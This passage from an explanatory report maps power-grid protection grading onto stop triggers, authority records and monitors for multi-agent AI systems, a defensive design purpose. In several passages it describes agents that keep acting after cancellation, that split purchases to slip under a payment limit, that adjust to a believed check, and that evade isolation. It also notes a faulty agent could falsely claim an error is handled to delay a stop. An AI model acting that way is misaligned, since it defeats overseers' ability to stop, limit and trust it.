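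Stopping agents faster would shorten the margin, but a stop message alone isn't reliable. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks and found that, in all of them, a tool could still take effect after the framework had reported the run cancelled. Khan built a gate outside the frameworks that every external action must pass through. It added about 1 ms to each write and blocked every violation measured in the tests, provided that no action could bypass it. If messages between agents also had to pass through such a gate, and this cut the stopping time from 10 s to 1 s, the margin would fall to 13 s. The workflow trigger could then act at 18 s, when 13 agents would hold the error.

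### Adding a blocking signal

If the agent trigger isn't working, most of the 27 s is wasted. A blocking signal lets the workflow trigger detect the failure sooner. Suppose it also detects the false number at 5 s and immediately queries the agent trigger. If no reply arrives within 2 s, the workflow trigger orders a stop at about 7 s. A reply blocks this fast stage, but the slower stage keeps counting towards 27 s.

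| What the agent trigger does | Workflow stop ordered | Agents holding the error then | Last agent stops by | Agents holding the error by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends no reply | 7 s | 1 | 17 s | 13 |
| Replies, but fails to stop the agent | 27 s | 40 | 37 s | 121 |

The last column assumes that agents keep passing on the error until they stop. Holding all handoffs at 7 s could confine the error to the first agent, but the 1 s margin is less than the 2 s timing error of a single trigger.

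The 2 s wait starts with the query, so a late agent trigger can still reply in time as long as its software is running. If each trigger used its own clock, a late signal from the agent trigger combined with an early decision by the workflow trigger could stop a workflow even though its agent trigger was working.

The signal that holds back the workflow trigger must come from software that the agent can't change. Otherwise a faulty agent could hold back the trigger by claiming that someone was already dealing with the error. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly requires that agents in safety tests be unable to modify the records or the shutdown controls.

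Engineers could also require the agent trigger to renew its signal every 2 s. The workflow trigger would then detect if the agent trigger crashed after its first reply. It wouldn't detect an agent that kept running after a stop order, because the agent trigger would keep sending the signal. The 27 s stage is still needed for that case.

### Comparing what enters a workflow with what leaves it

The equivalent of unit protection for AI agents compares the authority that enters a workflow with the authority its agents use or hand back. The measurements come from delegation records, which log who gave which agent permission to do what.

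Suppose a manager authorizes a workflow to spend $20,000. Its agents place orders for $14,000 and return $6,000 of unused authority, so the difference between the authority granted and the authority used or returned is zero. If they had placed orders for $17,000 and still returned $6,000, the total would exceed the grant by $3,000. The workflow trigger could then act at once, because the fault must lie inside the workflow or in its records.

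The comparison detects only unauthorised spending. If an agent sends $14,000 of authorised money to the false bank account, the totals still balance, and only the check on the message can catch it. Like a differential relay, the comparison also provides no backup for neighbouring workflows.

Delegation records can also show whether a stop has worked. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that cancelling a task only requests a stop. Work may continue because a message is still queued or another service has already accepted part of the job. In their method, withdrawing an authorisation freezes the list of handoffs made under it, and each service blocks further actions that rely on it. Every handoff has one record of being sent and must have exactly one final outcome: accepted, rejected or expired. Accepted work must also finish, stop or continue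 under a different valid authorisation.

Suppose a workflow has sent 12 handoffs, and the records show 8 accepted, 2 rejected and 1 expired. One handoff is unaccounted for, so the workflow can't yet count as stopped. Zhu and Wang's system gives one of three verdicts:

- Quiescent: the barriers are in place and all the work is accounted for.
- Not quiescent: there is evidence of work that can still act.
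- Indeterminate: evidence is missing or contradictory. Waiting longer doesn't turn this into success.

In their tests, an action scheduled earlier still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only withdrew the authorisation. It was rejected in two runs that also used barriers. All 17 tests gave the expected result, but they didn't involve real outside services.

The method can also keep a stop selective. If an agent works for two managers and one withdraws authority, the agent can continue their shared work under the other's authority only after an explicit new authorisation check. This isn't possible without good records, and *Safe AI Evaluation* warns that incomplete task records may force a shutdown to interrupt unrelated work.

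Checking an individual record takes little time. *AIP* (2026) reports that verifying a compact delegation token took 0.049 ms in one programming language and 0.189 ms in another, and that the protocol added 0.086% to the total response time of a working multi-agent system. Each further delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes, so a chain of five adds less than 2 kB. Searching the full history takes longer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that dozens of calls and thousands of retrieved documents can produce a record too large to query quickly, and suggests keeping full detail only for high-risk actions.

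The comparison is harder across organisations. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no standard ensures that organisations keep consistent logs or even use compatible formats. Records can also be forged. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares three designs and finds that requiring signatures from both the delegating organisation and the recipient stops someone who has stolen only the recipient's key from inventing a delegation. Until organisations share consistent records that are hard to forge, the comparison suits the workflow and organisation levels better than the ecosystem level.

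### Suspending low-priority work in blocks

When no single agent is at fault but the agents' combined demand exceeds what a shared service can provide, load shedding is the better model, with low-priority work suspended in blocks.

Suppose a company's payment-approval service can handle 100 requests a second but receives 130, so its queue grows by 30 a second. The company divides its less urgent work into four blocks of 13 requests a second each, starting with background research. Detection takes 2 s and a block's agents take 10 s to stop, so suspending a block takes 12 s.

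| Block | Queue length at which it starts to act | Reached | Block suspended | Requests a second afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 17 s | 29 s | 117 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 37 s | 49 s | 104 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 123 s | 135 s | 91 |
| 4 | 2,000 | Never | – | – |

The set points are spaced by the same rule as load-shedding blocks. The queue grows by at most 30 × 12 = 360 requests while a block is stopping. That is less than the 500 between set points, so each block can take effect before the next starts to act.

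After block 3 is shed, the queue shrinks by 9 requests a second and clears in about three minutes. Restoring block 3 at that point would raise the load to 104 requests a second and make the queue grow again. The company should wait until other demand has fallen by at least 4 requests a second, and then restore one block at a time.

The choice of agents in each block also matters. Suspending a block with an agent that removes duplicate requests from the queue could add more load than it saves, just as disconnecting a feeder with many solar panels can deepen a power shortfall.

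### When the widest level should act first

Waiting for a narrower trigger makes sense only if the rest of the system can withstand the delay. *Short-Time-Delay and Instantaneous Override* (2005), a guide from the fuse maker Cooper Bussmann, notes that equipment needs reinforcement if its circuit breaker has a deliberate delay.

For agents, reinforcement means keeping actions reversible for longer than the delay. With the 27 s rule, the last agent stops at 37 s, or 39 s if the trigger runs 2 s late. A bank that held agents' payments for 40 s could still cancel any payment they made before the stop. Reid and colleagues also recommend cancellation windows and saved checkpoints that let a long task return to a known good state.

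The widest level should act at once on severe, irreversible harm, such as deleting the only backups or sending a dangerous command to industrial equipment.

A simple rule can help decide where to draw the line. An immediate wide stop is worthwhile if

chance the alarm is real × chance the narrower triggers fail × cost of the harm > cost of the wide stop

Suppose half of such alarms are real, the narrower triggers would act too late or fail 2% of the time, and a company-wide stop costs $200,000. There is then a 1% chance that the alarm is real and the narrower triggers won't prevent the harm, so an immediate stop is worthwhile if the harm would cost more than $20 million. If the narrower triggers have no chance of acting in time, that threshold drops to $400,000. The comparison also has to include any harm the stop could cause, such as leaving a trading position exposed.

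The company should settle the list of such actions in advance, because there will be no time for the calculation during an incident. A blocking signal must not be able to hold back this stage. The shutdown must also disable scheduled tasks and saved instructions, because stopping the agents could otherwise set off new activity. *Safe AI Evaluation* warns of programs that start a task when they stop receiving a regular signal from an agent.

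A precedent in financial regulation is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately on every trading venue they use. Each firm is responsible for its own stop. The stop can't reverse completed trades, so it has to come early.

The stop shouldn't depend entirely on one person. *The Law of Stop* gives the example of a pilot who continues an unstable landing approach although the rules require a go-around, and notes that anyone present can press the red button on an escalator. An agent system could combine an automatic trigger for the listed actions with a manual stop that any employee can use. Restarting should require someone with more authority, since a mistaken restart could let the harm continue.

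### Testing the design

Engineers can check the order in which triggers act by fault injection, which means deliberately introducing faults and observing the result. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. The most useful tests of this design would disable the triggers as well as the agents.

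| Injected fault | Expected response | Expected time of the stop order |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails once | No trigger acts above the tool-call level | – |
| An agent sends a false account number | The agent trigger acts and the workflow continues | 5 s |
| The same, with the agent trigger switched off | The workflow trigger acts | 7 s |
| The same, with an agent trigger that replies but can't stop the agent | The workflow trigger acts | 27 s |
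| Fifty agents in different workflows receive the same false number | Fifty agent triggers act, and the organisation trigger doesn't | 5 s |

Researchers have built tools for parts of this. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) injects faults between agents and their tools, based on incidents from 1,774 software repositories. The faults can be permanent, temporary or intermittent. Intermittent faults would test the reset conditions well, because a tool might pass its test call and then fail again. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) records each injected fault alongside the steps of the workflow, so engineers can see whether a problem stays local or spreads.

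*MA-Mesh* (2026) tests sudden termination of agents, altered prompts, faulty inputs and outputs, and all of these together. But the combined test assigns faults to each agent independently, so one flaw is unlikely to affect every agent at the same moment. A common-mode test would have to inject the same fault into many agents at once.

Agents need whole-fleet simulation as much as grid devices do. If a workflow stops, for example, its users may send their jobs to another workflow and overload it. The simulation should include the triggers, their shared monitor, the retries that follow a stop, and false alarms. If a company has 1,000 agents and its monitor wrongly flags each one about once every 1,000 hours, there will be about one false stop an hour. But if a faulty update makes the monitor flag all 1,000 agents together, the agent triggers will stop them all, and the organisation trigger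 will also act if any messages continue after 49 s.

The simulation also needs measured stop times. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) sends a halt after an agent's first or second command in a longer task, then counts how many more commands the agent runs. It compares a halt sent in the conversation with one that appears in a command's output. To set a grading margin, engineers would also need the time from the halt to the last external effect, including effects caused by other agents the stopped agent had started.

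The margin has to cover the slowest stops rather than the average. If 100 test stops all finish within 10 s, engineers can be about 95% confident that no more than 3% of stops under the same conditions will take longer. To lower that 3% to 0.3%, they would need about 1,000 test stops, all finishing within 10 s. A new model, tool or framework could change the stop time, so they would have to repeat the tests after each change.

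## Where does the electrical comparison fail for AI agents?

The trigger levels sketched for AI agents rely on seven assumptions borrowed from power grids, and agents break all of them to some extent. The table ranks the assumptions by how badly their failure undermines grading. A failure is worst when it defeats every level at once and no change of settings can fix it.

| Rank | Assumption on the grid | How agents break it | Reply from power practice |
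|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A fault starts in one place | Agents running one model can make the same error together | Partial: protect the shared source and vary the devices |
| 2 | A fault shows in one measurable quantity | A false message can look like a true one | Partial: combine measurements |
| 3 | Opening the breaker ends the fault | Copies stay in memories, files and other agents | None |
| 4 | Engineers have a map of the circuit | Agents form new links as they work | Good: directional and differential relays, adaptive settings |
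| 5 | The protected equipment doesn't react to the setting | Agents may adjust to a trigger | None |
| 6 | One authority sets all the margins | Agents cross company borders | Good: binding standards for many owners |
| 7 | Disconnection is safe | Interrupted work stays half done, and tasks move to other agents | Good: spare capacity and staged reconnection |

### Errors that start everywhere at once

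Agents that run on the same language model share its weaknesses, so an input that misleads one may mislead them all. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built six kinds of multi-agent workflow on three Qwen language models and tested them on questions that required facts from several documents. An error in the input that all the agents shared cut accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while the same kind of error in one agent's input cut it by only about 2 to 4 points.

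A more capable model didn't solve the problem. The largest of the three models was the most accurate when there were no errors, but its accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 points when the error was shared. In a mesh workflow, where agents exchange messages freely, one smaller model's accuracy fell from 38% to 8%.

A single faulty agent causes only a small loss, which suits grading because a narrow trigger could deal with that agent while the rest carry on. When the agents share an error, each agent's trigger detects a fault and stops that agent. Each trigger has acted selectively, but the company has lost the whole service, much as a region loses its solar farms in a common-mode trip. Longer delays upstream would not prevent this, because no upstream trigger has acted.

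Power engineers would look for the fault at the point all the affected devices share. If a busbar that supplies fifty feeders short-circuits, the busbar's own protection should clear the fault. Similarly, if fifty agents read the same false supplier record, the record is the faulty part. A trigger that detected the same error in many agents' messages could withdraw the record and leave the agents running.

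That works for shared data but not for a shared model, since withdrawing the model stops every agent that depends on it. The company would need a second model that is ready to take over and makes different mistakes from the first.

How different the mistakes are depends on the correlation between agents' errors, ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. A group of N agents is worth about this many independent ones:

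effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the correlation ρ among agents that forecast the answers to 50 questions. Between agents running the same model, ρ was 0.68, so ten of them were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent, at 70.2%. Between different models, ρ was 0.40, so ten agents were equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.5 for the different models.

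*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Part of the correlation may come from how the study measured error, as the forecast probability minus the outcome. Two models that gave an event a 50% chance would have identical errors, whatever their reasons.

Buying models from several companies therefore helps less than one would expect from the number of companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models and models from the same company made more similar errors, but that models from different companies also shared errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how similarly models behave instead of counting suppliers. Reid and colleagues point out that the AI Village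 agents that spent days searching for an invented contact list came from several companies.

Backup levels also catch less when they tend to miss the same errors as the levels before them. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of errors. If they fail independently, 0.1% of errors get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If each later monitor instead misses half of the errors that got past the one before, 2.5% get past all three (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 25 times as many.

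The best remedy is to include some safeguards that don't use a language model. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which 21 agents each build a portfolio by a different method, and warns that one shared model could turn them into "a single hidden bet". It suggests combining several models with ordinary optimisation programs. For the false account number, the equivalent is a fixed rule that compares each number with the supplier's record. Such rules catch only the errors that someone anticipated.

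Some failures among AI agents have no starting point. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues warned in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) that a collection of safe agents isn't necessarily safe as a whole. Their later report describes harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions, which investigators can attribute only to the group. A trigger that acts on single agents can't isolate a faulty one in these cases, so suspending work in blocks is the better response.

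This assumption ranks first because, if it fails, grading has no benefit even when every trigger works. The triggers still stop the error but no longer keep the loss small.

### Errors that look normal

An overcurrent relay relies on the gap between load current and fault current, but an agent's messages may have no such gap. *ConsistencyGate* (2026), a paper on false entries in agents' memories, gives the example of a record that Alice graduated in 2015 instead of 2012, the year in the source. The false record is as relevant and as recent as the true one, so a filter based on relevance or age can't separate them.

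Many designs therefore use a language model as a judge. Before measuring how errors spread, Yu and colleagues checked how well such judges agree. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the same pairs of outputs, and their agreement was 0.93 for factual errors and 0.75 for hallucinations, where 1 is perfect agreement. The cheaper model chosen for the main experiments agreed with the average of their scores at 0.87 and 0.60, respectively. These figures don't measure accuracy, since judges that make the same mistakes would still agree.

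Judges can also misread a correct message. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study in which researchers gave agents planning a trip false details, including the wrong destination and weather for the wrong month. When other agents reported these mistakes, the judge treated the reports as errors. A trigger connected to that judge would stop the agents that had noticed the mistakes.

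Even an accurate judge produces mostly false alarms when false messages are rare. Suppose one message in 1,000 is false, and the judge catches 90% of false messages but wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. Among 100,000 messages, it flags 90 of the 100 false ones and 999 of the 99,900 sound ones, so about 11 in 12 flags are mistaken. A design that stops an agent after one flagged message would mostly stop agents whose messages were sound.

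Relays face a milder version of this problem, since an overloaded line can resemble a distant fault. Engineers add measurements to tell them apart, such as the ratio of voltage to current or the direction of the current. In an agent system, if two independent checks with the same error rates both had to flag a message, they would catch 81 of the 100 false messages and flag only about 10 sound ones. Two judges running on the same model wouldn't be independent, so the second check should use different evidence, such as the original document.

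*From Spark to Fire* tests a layer of this kind. The layer splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims already confirmed. It passes on those that follow from the confirmed claims and returns those that contradict them to the sender. The operator decides how many of the uncertain claims to verify. The layer kept a planted error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

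Checking can look more effective than it is. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure with the same tools, prompts and computing budget. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. The paper also reports that teams with no cross-checking amplified errors 17.2 times, and teams with a central coordinator 4.4 times, but these figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not how often teams failed.

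No safeguard, graded or not, would stop an undetectable error. The assumption that errors can be detected ranks second because better checks improve every level without changing the order in which the levels act.

### Copies that outlive the trip

A short circuit ends when the current stops. An agent's error is information, and stopping the agent leaves every copy in place.

*From Spark to Fire* measured how far one error spreads by planting a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the instructions of the first agent to act. In five of six widely used frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some teams with a reviewer. In the two frameworks where a central agent directs the others, an error that began with the central agent reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

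The agents rarely dropped the error unprompted. In the study's fitted model, the chance that an agent would abandon the error in a given round was between 0 and 2.5%. At 2.5%, about half of the agents would still hold it after 27 rounds, even if nobody repeated it to them. Later corrections also came after more work had relied on the error, about one round for a correction at step 2 and nearly four for a correction at step 6.

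*Hallucination Cascade* found the opposite tendency in 500 experiments with three models. Along chains of three agents, the hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, with small losses in factual consistency and quality at each step. The two results may be compatible, since agents can use their own knowledge to revise each other's answers on general topics but have no independent way to check a notice about their company's data source.

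Errors saved in memory last longer than those in messages, because agents retrieve them again in later tasks:

- In the tests for *ConsistencyGate*, half of the stored facts were false by design. Without a check on what entered the memory, the agents' scores for answering questions fell to between 0.23 and 0.47 out of 1.
- *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) describes a store that became 99% false without an attacker. After the first false records, the agent wrote all the others itself, in good faith, from what it had read.
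- *Memory Contagion* (2026) found that a biased preference for length could pass from one agent to later ones through stored examples, even when only 20% of the examples had the bias. A bias towards authority didn't spread, so persistence depends on the kind of error.

Shared memory makes this worse. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports that harmful content spreads more readily through a memory store that many agents share than through separate stores.

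Power protection offers no method for removing copies of a false entry, because a short circuit doesn't leave copies of itself in healthy equipment. The remedy has to come from record-keeping. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), another survey, recommends isolating the false entry and recording where its copies went before deleting anything, since deletion can destroy the evidence needed to find the rest. The repair then has to reach summaries and agents further down the chain. According to *MemSecBench* (2026), it can still fail by leaving false content in place or by removing sound content along with it.

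A trip for agents therefore means both stopping the agents and recalling the copies. Stopping might take seconds, but the recall could take hours, too long for a grading margin. The triggers can be graded by stopping time alone, as long as no workflow restarts until the recall is complete. Persistence ranks third because it slows recovery more than it disrupts the order of the trips.

### Links that nobody drew

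Engineers need to know how the agents are connected before they can decide which trigger should wait for which. Building a new line on a grid takes planning and money, but an agent can form a new connection by sending a message or writing to a file that another agent happens to read.

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 test agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, compare agent systems with power grids, where researchers have long studied cascading failures. They consider mapping dependencies an open problem and note that no single agent sees the whole system.

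The connections between agents can also change during a task. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) found that claims which drew early attention from other agents later attracted a disproportionate share of activity, and that this effect grew with the size of the group. An agent on the edge of a workflow could therefore become central within minutes. A delay that was safe for it at the start might then be too long, because errors spread further from a central agent.

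Meshed grids have the same problem in a weaker form, because the current can change direction when a line or generator drops out. Directional relays detect which way the current is flowing, and adaptive relays recalculate their settings. Differential relays need only a measurement at every boundary of their own zone, so they don't depend on the layout of the surrounding network. The equivalent for agents is a gate that all messages and actions must pass through before leaving a workflow.

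The electrical comparison weakens if one exit lacks a gate. A differential relay detects current that escapes through an unmeasured branch because that current is missing from the total. An agent that sends a copy of a message still has the original, so nothing is missing. Delegated money behaves more like current, because an agent can't spend the same dollar twice under the same grant. When some links are hidden, comparing authority granted with authority used therefore works better than any comparison of messages.

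Good records of who sent what can also help find the faulty agent. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent in a workflow and tried to identify it from changes in the agents' inputs and outputs. Choosing the agent whose output had changed most was right 43% of the time. Their method, which subtracted the change each agent had inherited from earlier agents, was right 77% of the time. False identifications fell from 23% to 5%. But the method needs about 100 earlier measurements of each agent, so it suits stable workflows better than ones that change with each task.

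### Agents that adjust to the trigger

Traders may sell faster as a price nears a halt threshold, and agents might also change their behaviour near a trigger, even without intending to evade it. Suppose an agent has to buy $14,000 of parts and the payment tool refuses any order above $5,000. Splitting the purchase into three orders is an obvious next step for a system that tries another route when one fails, and all three would pass.

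Keeping a safeguard's triggers secret offers limited protection. METR reports that agents in the July incident changed how they worked because of what they believed an automated check detected, although OpenAI apparently hadn't implemented that check. An agent that guesses wrongly about a trigger may behave oddly where no trigger exists.

Power engineering has no solution for agents whose behavior depends on a safeguard's setting. Inverters limit their current during a fault, which can make a relay operate incorrectly, but they are responding to the fault and not to the relay's setting. Financial rules and ordinary accounting offer more useful lessons. For example, a limit on the total paid for a job is harder to satisfy by accident than a limit on each order.

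Engineers could measure the reaction by giving the same tasks to two groups of agents with different thresholds, say $5,000 and $8,000. If orders clustered just below $5,000 in one group and just below $8,000 in the other, the threshold would be shaping behaviour. The margins would then need the same kind of extra allowance as halt thresholds in a stock market. Until somebody measures the effect, one incident is weak evidence of how common it is, so this assumption ranks only fifth. It would rank higher if the effect were large, because an agent that can predict one trigger can probably predict the wider ones too.

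### Margins across company borders

No single authority sets every relay in a power grid either. In North America, many companies own the equipment, and mandatory standards require them to coordinate it. Separate owners can therefore coordinate under common rules.

No such rule covers agents. Reporting on a three-day workshop of 30 specialists in Valencia, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) argue in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* that a person overseeing an agent needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and a procedure to follow. When several companies supply the parts of a workflow, that person may see only the final output while another company holds the logs. The research problems they list include who may suspend or withdraw approval for an agent.

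Without a common rule, the slowest company on a shared platform would also determine the margin for all the others. In the earlier example, the workflow trigger needed a margin of 22 s, of which 10 s was the time an agent takes to stop. If one company's agents took 40 s to stop, the margin would have to be 52 s for every company, and errors would have an extra 30 s to spread. A rule limiting the stopping time would prevent this, much as a grid company limits how long a breaker may take.

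Such rules can take a long time to write. North America's coordination standard for relays took effect almost 18 years after the 2003 blackout. But the gap mainly affects the ecosystem level, and a company can grade its own levels without waiting for anyone else.

### Why stopping is never free

The assumption that disconnection is safe weakens the comparison least, because it is false for power grids too. When a line trips, its power shifts to other lines, which can then fail as well, as happened in Ohio in 2003. Grid operators therefore keep enough spare capacity to survive the loss of any one component.

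The same arithmetic applies to agents. Suppose ten agents share a queue of work and each runs at 80% of its capacity. If a trigger stops two, the other eight must run at 100% to keep up. If it stops three, the remaining seven would need to run at 114%, so the queue grows. A company that expects to lose three agents at a time should therefore keep the normal load at or below 70%.

An agent is harder to interrupt safely than an electric current because it may leave work half-finished. Alternating current falls to zero 100 times a second on a 50 Hz grid, and a circuit breaker uses one of those moments to interrupt it. An agent's work has no such regular pause, so engineers have to create safe stopping points, for example after both halves of a pair of trades. When an agent can't finish, Xing and Lin suggest letting it continue in a simpler or more cautious way instead of stopping.

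Restarting an agent also needs care. *Always-On Agents* notes that when many agents read and write the same store, one may act on information that another has already replaced. An agent returning from a pause is a likely case, since its memory predates the pause. It should read the shared records again before writing to them.
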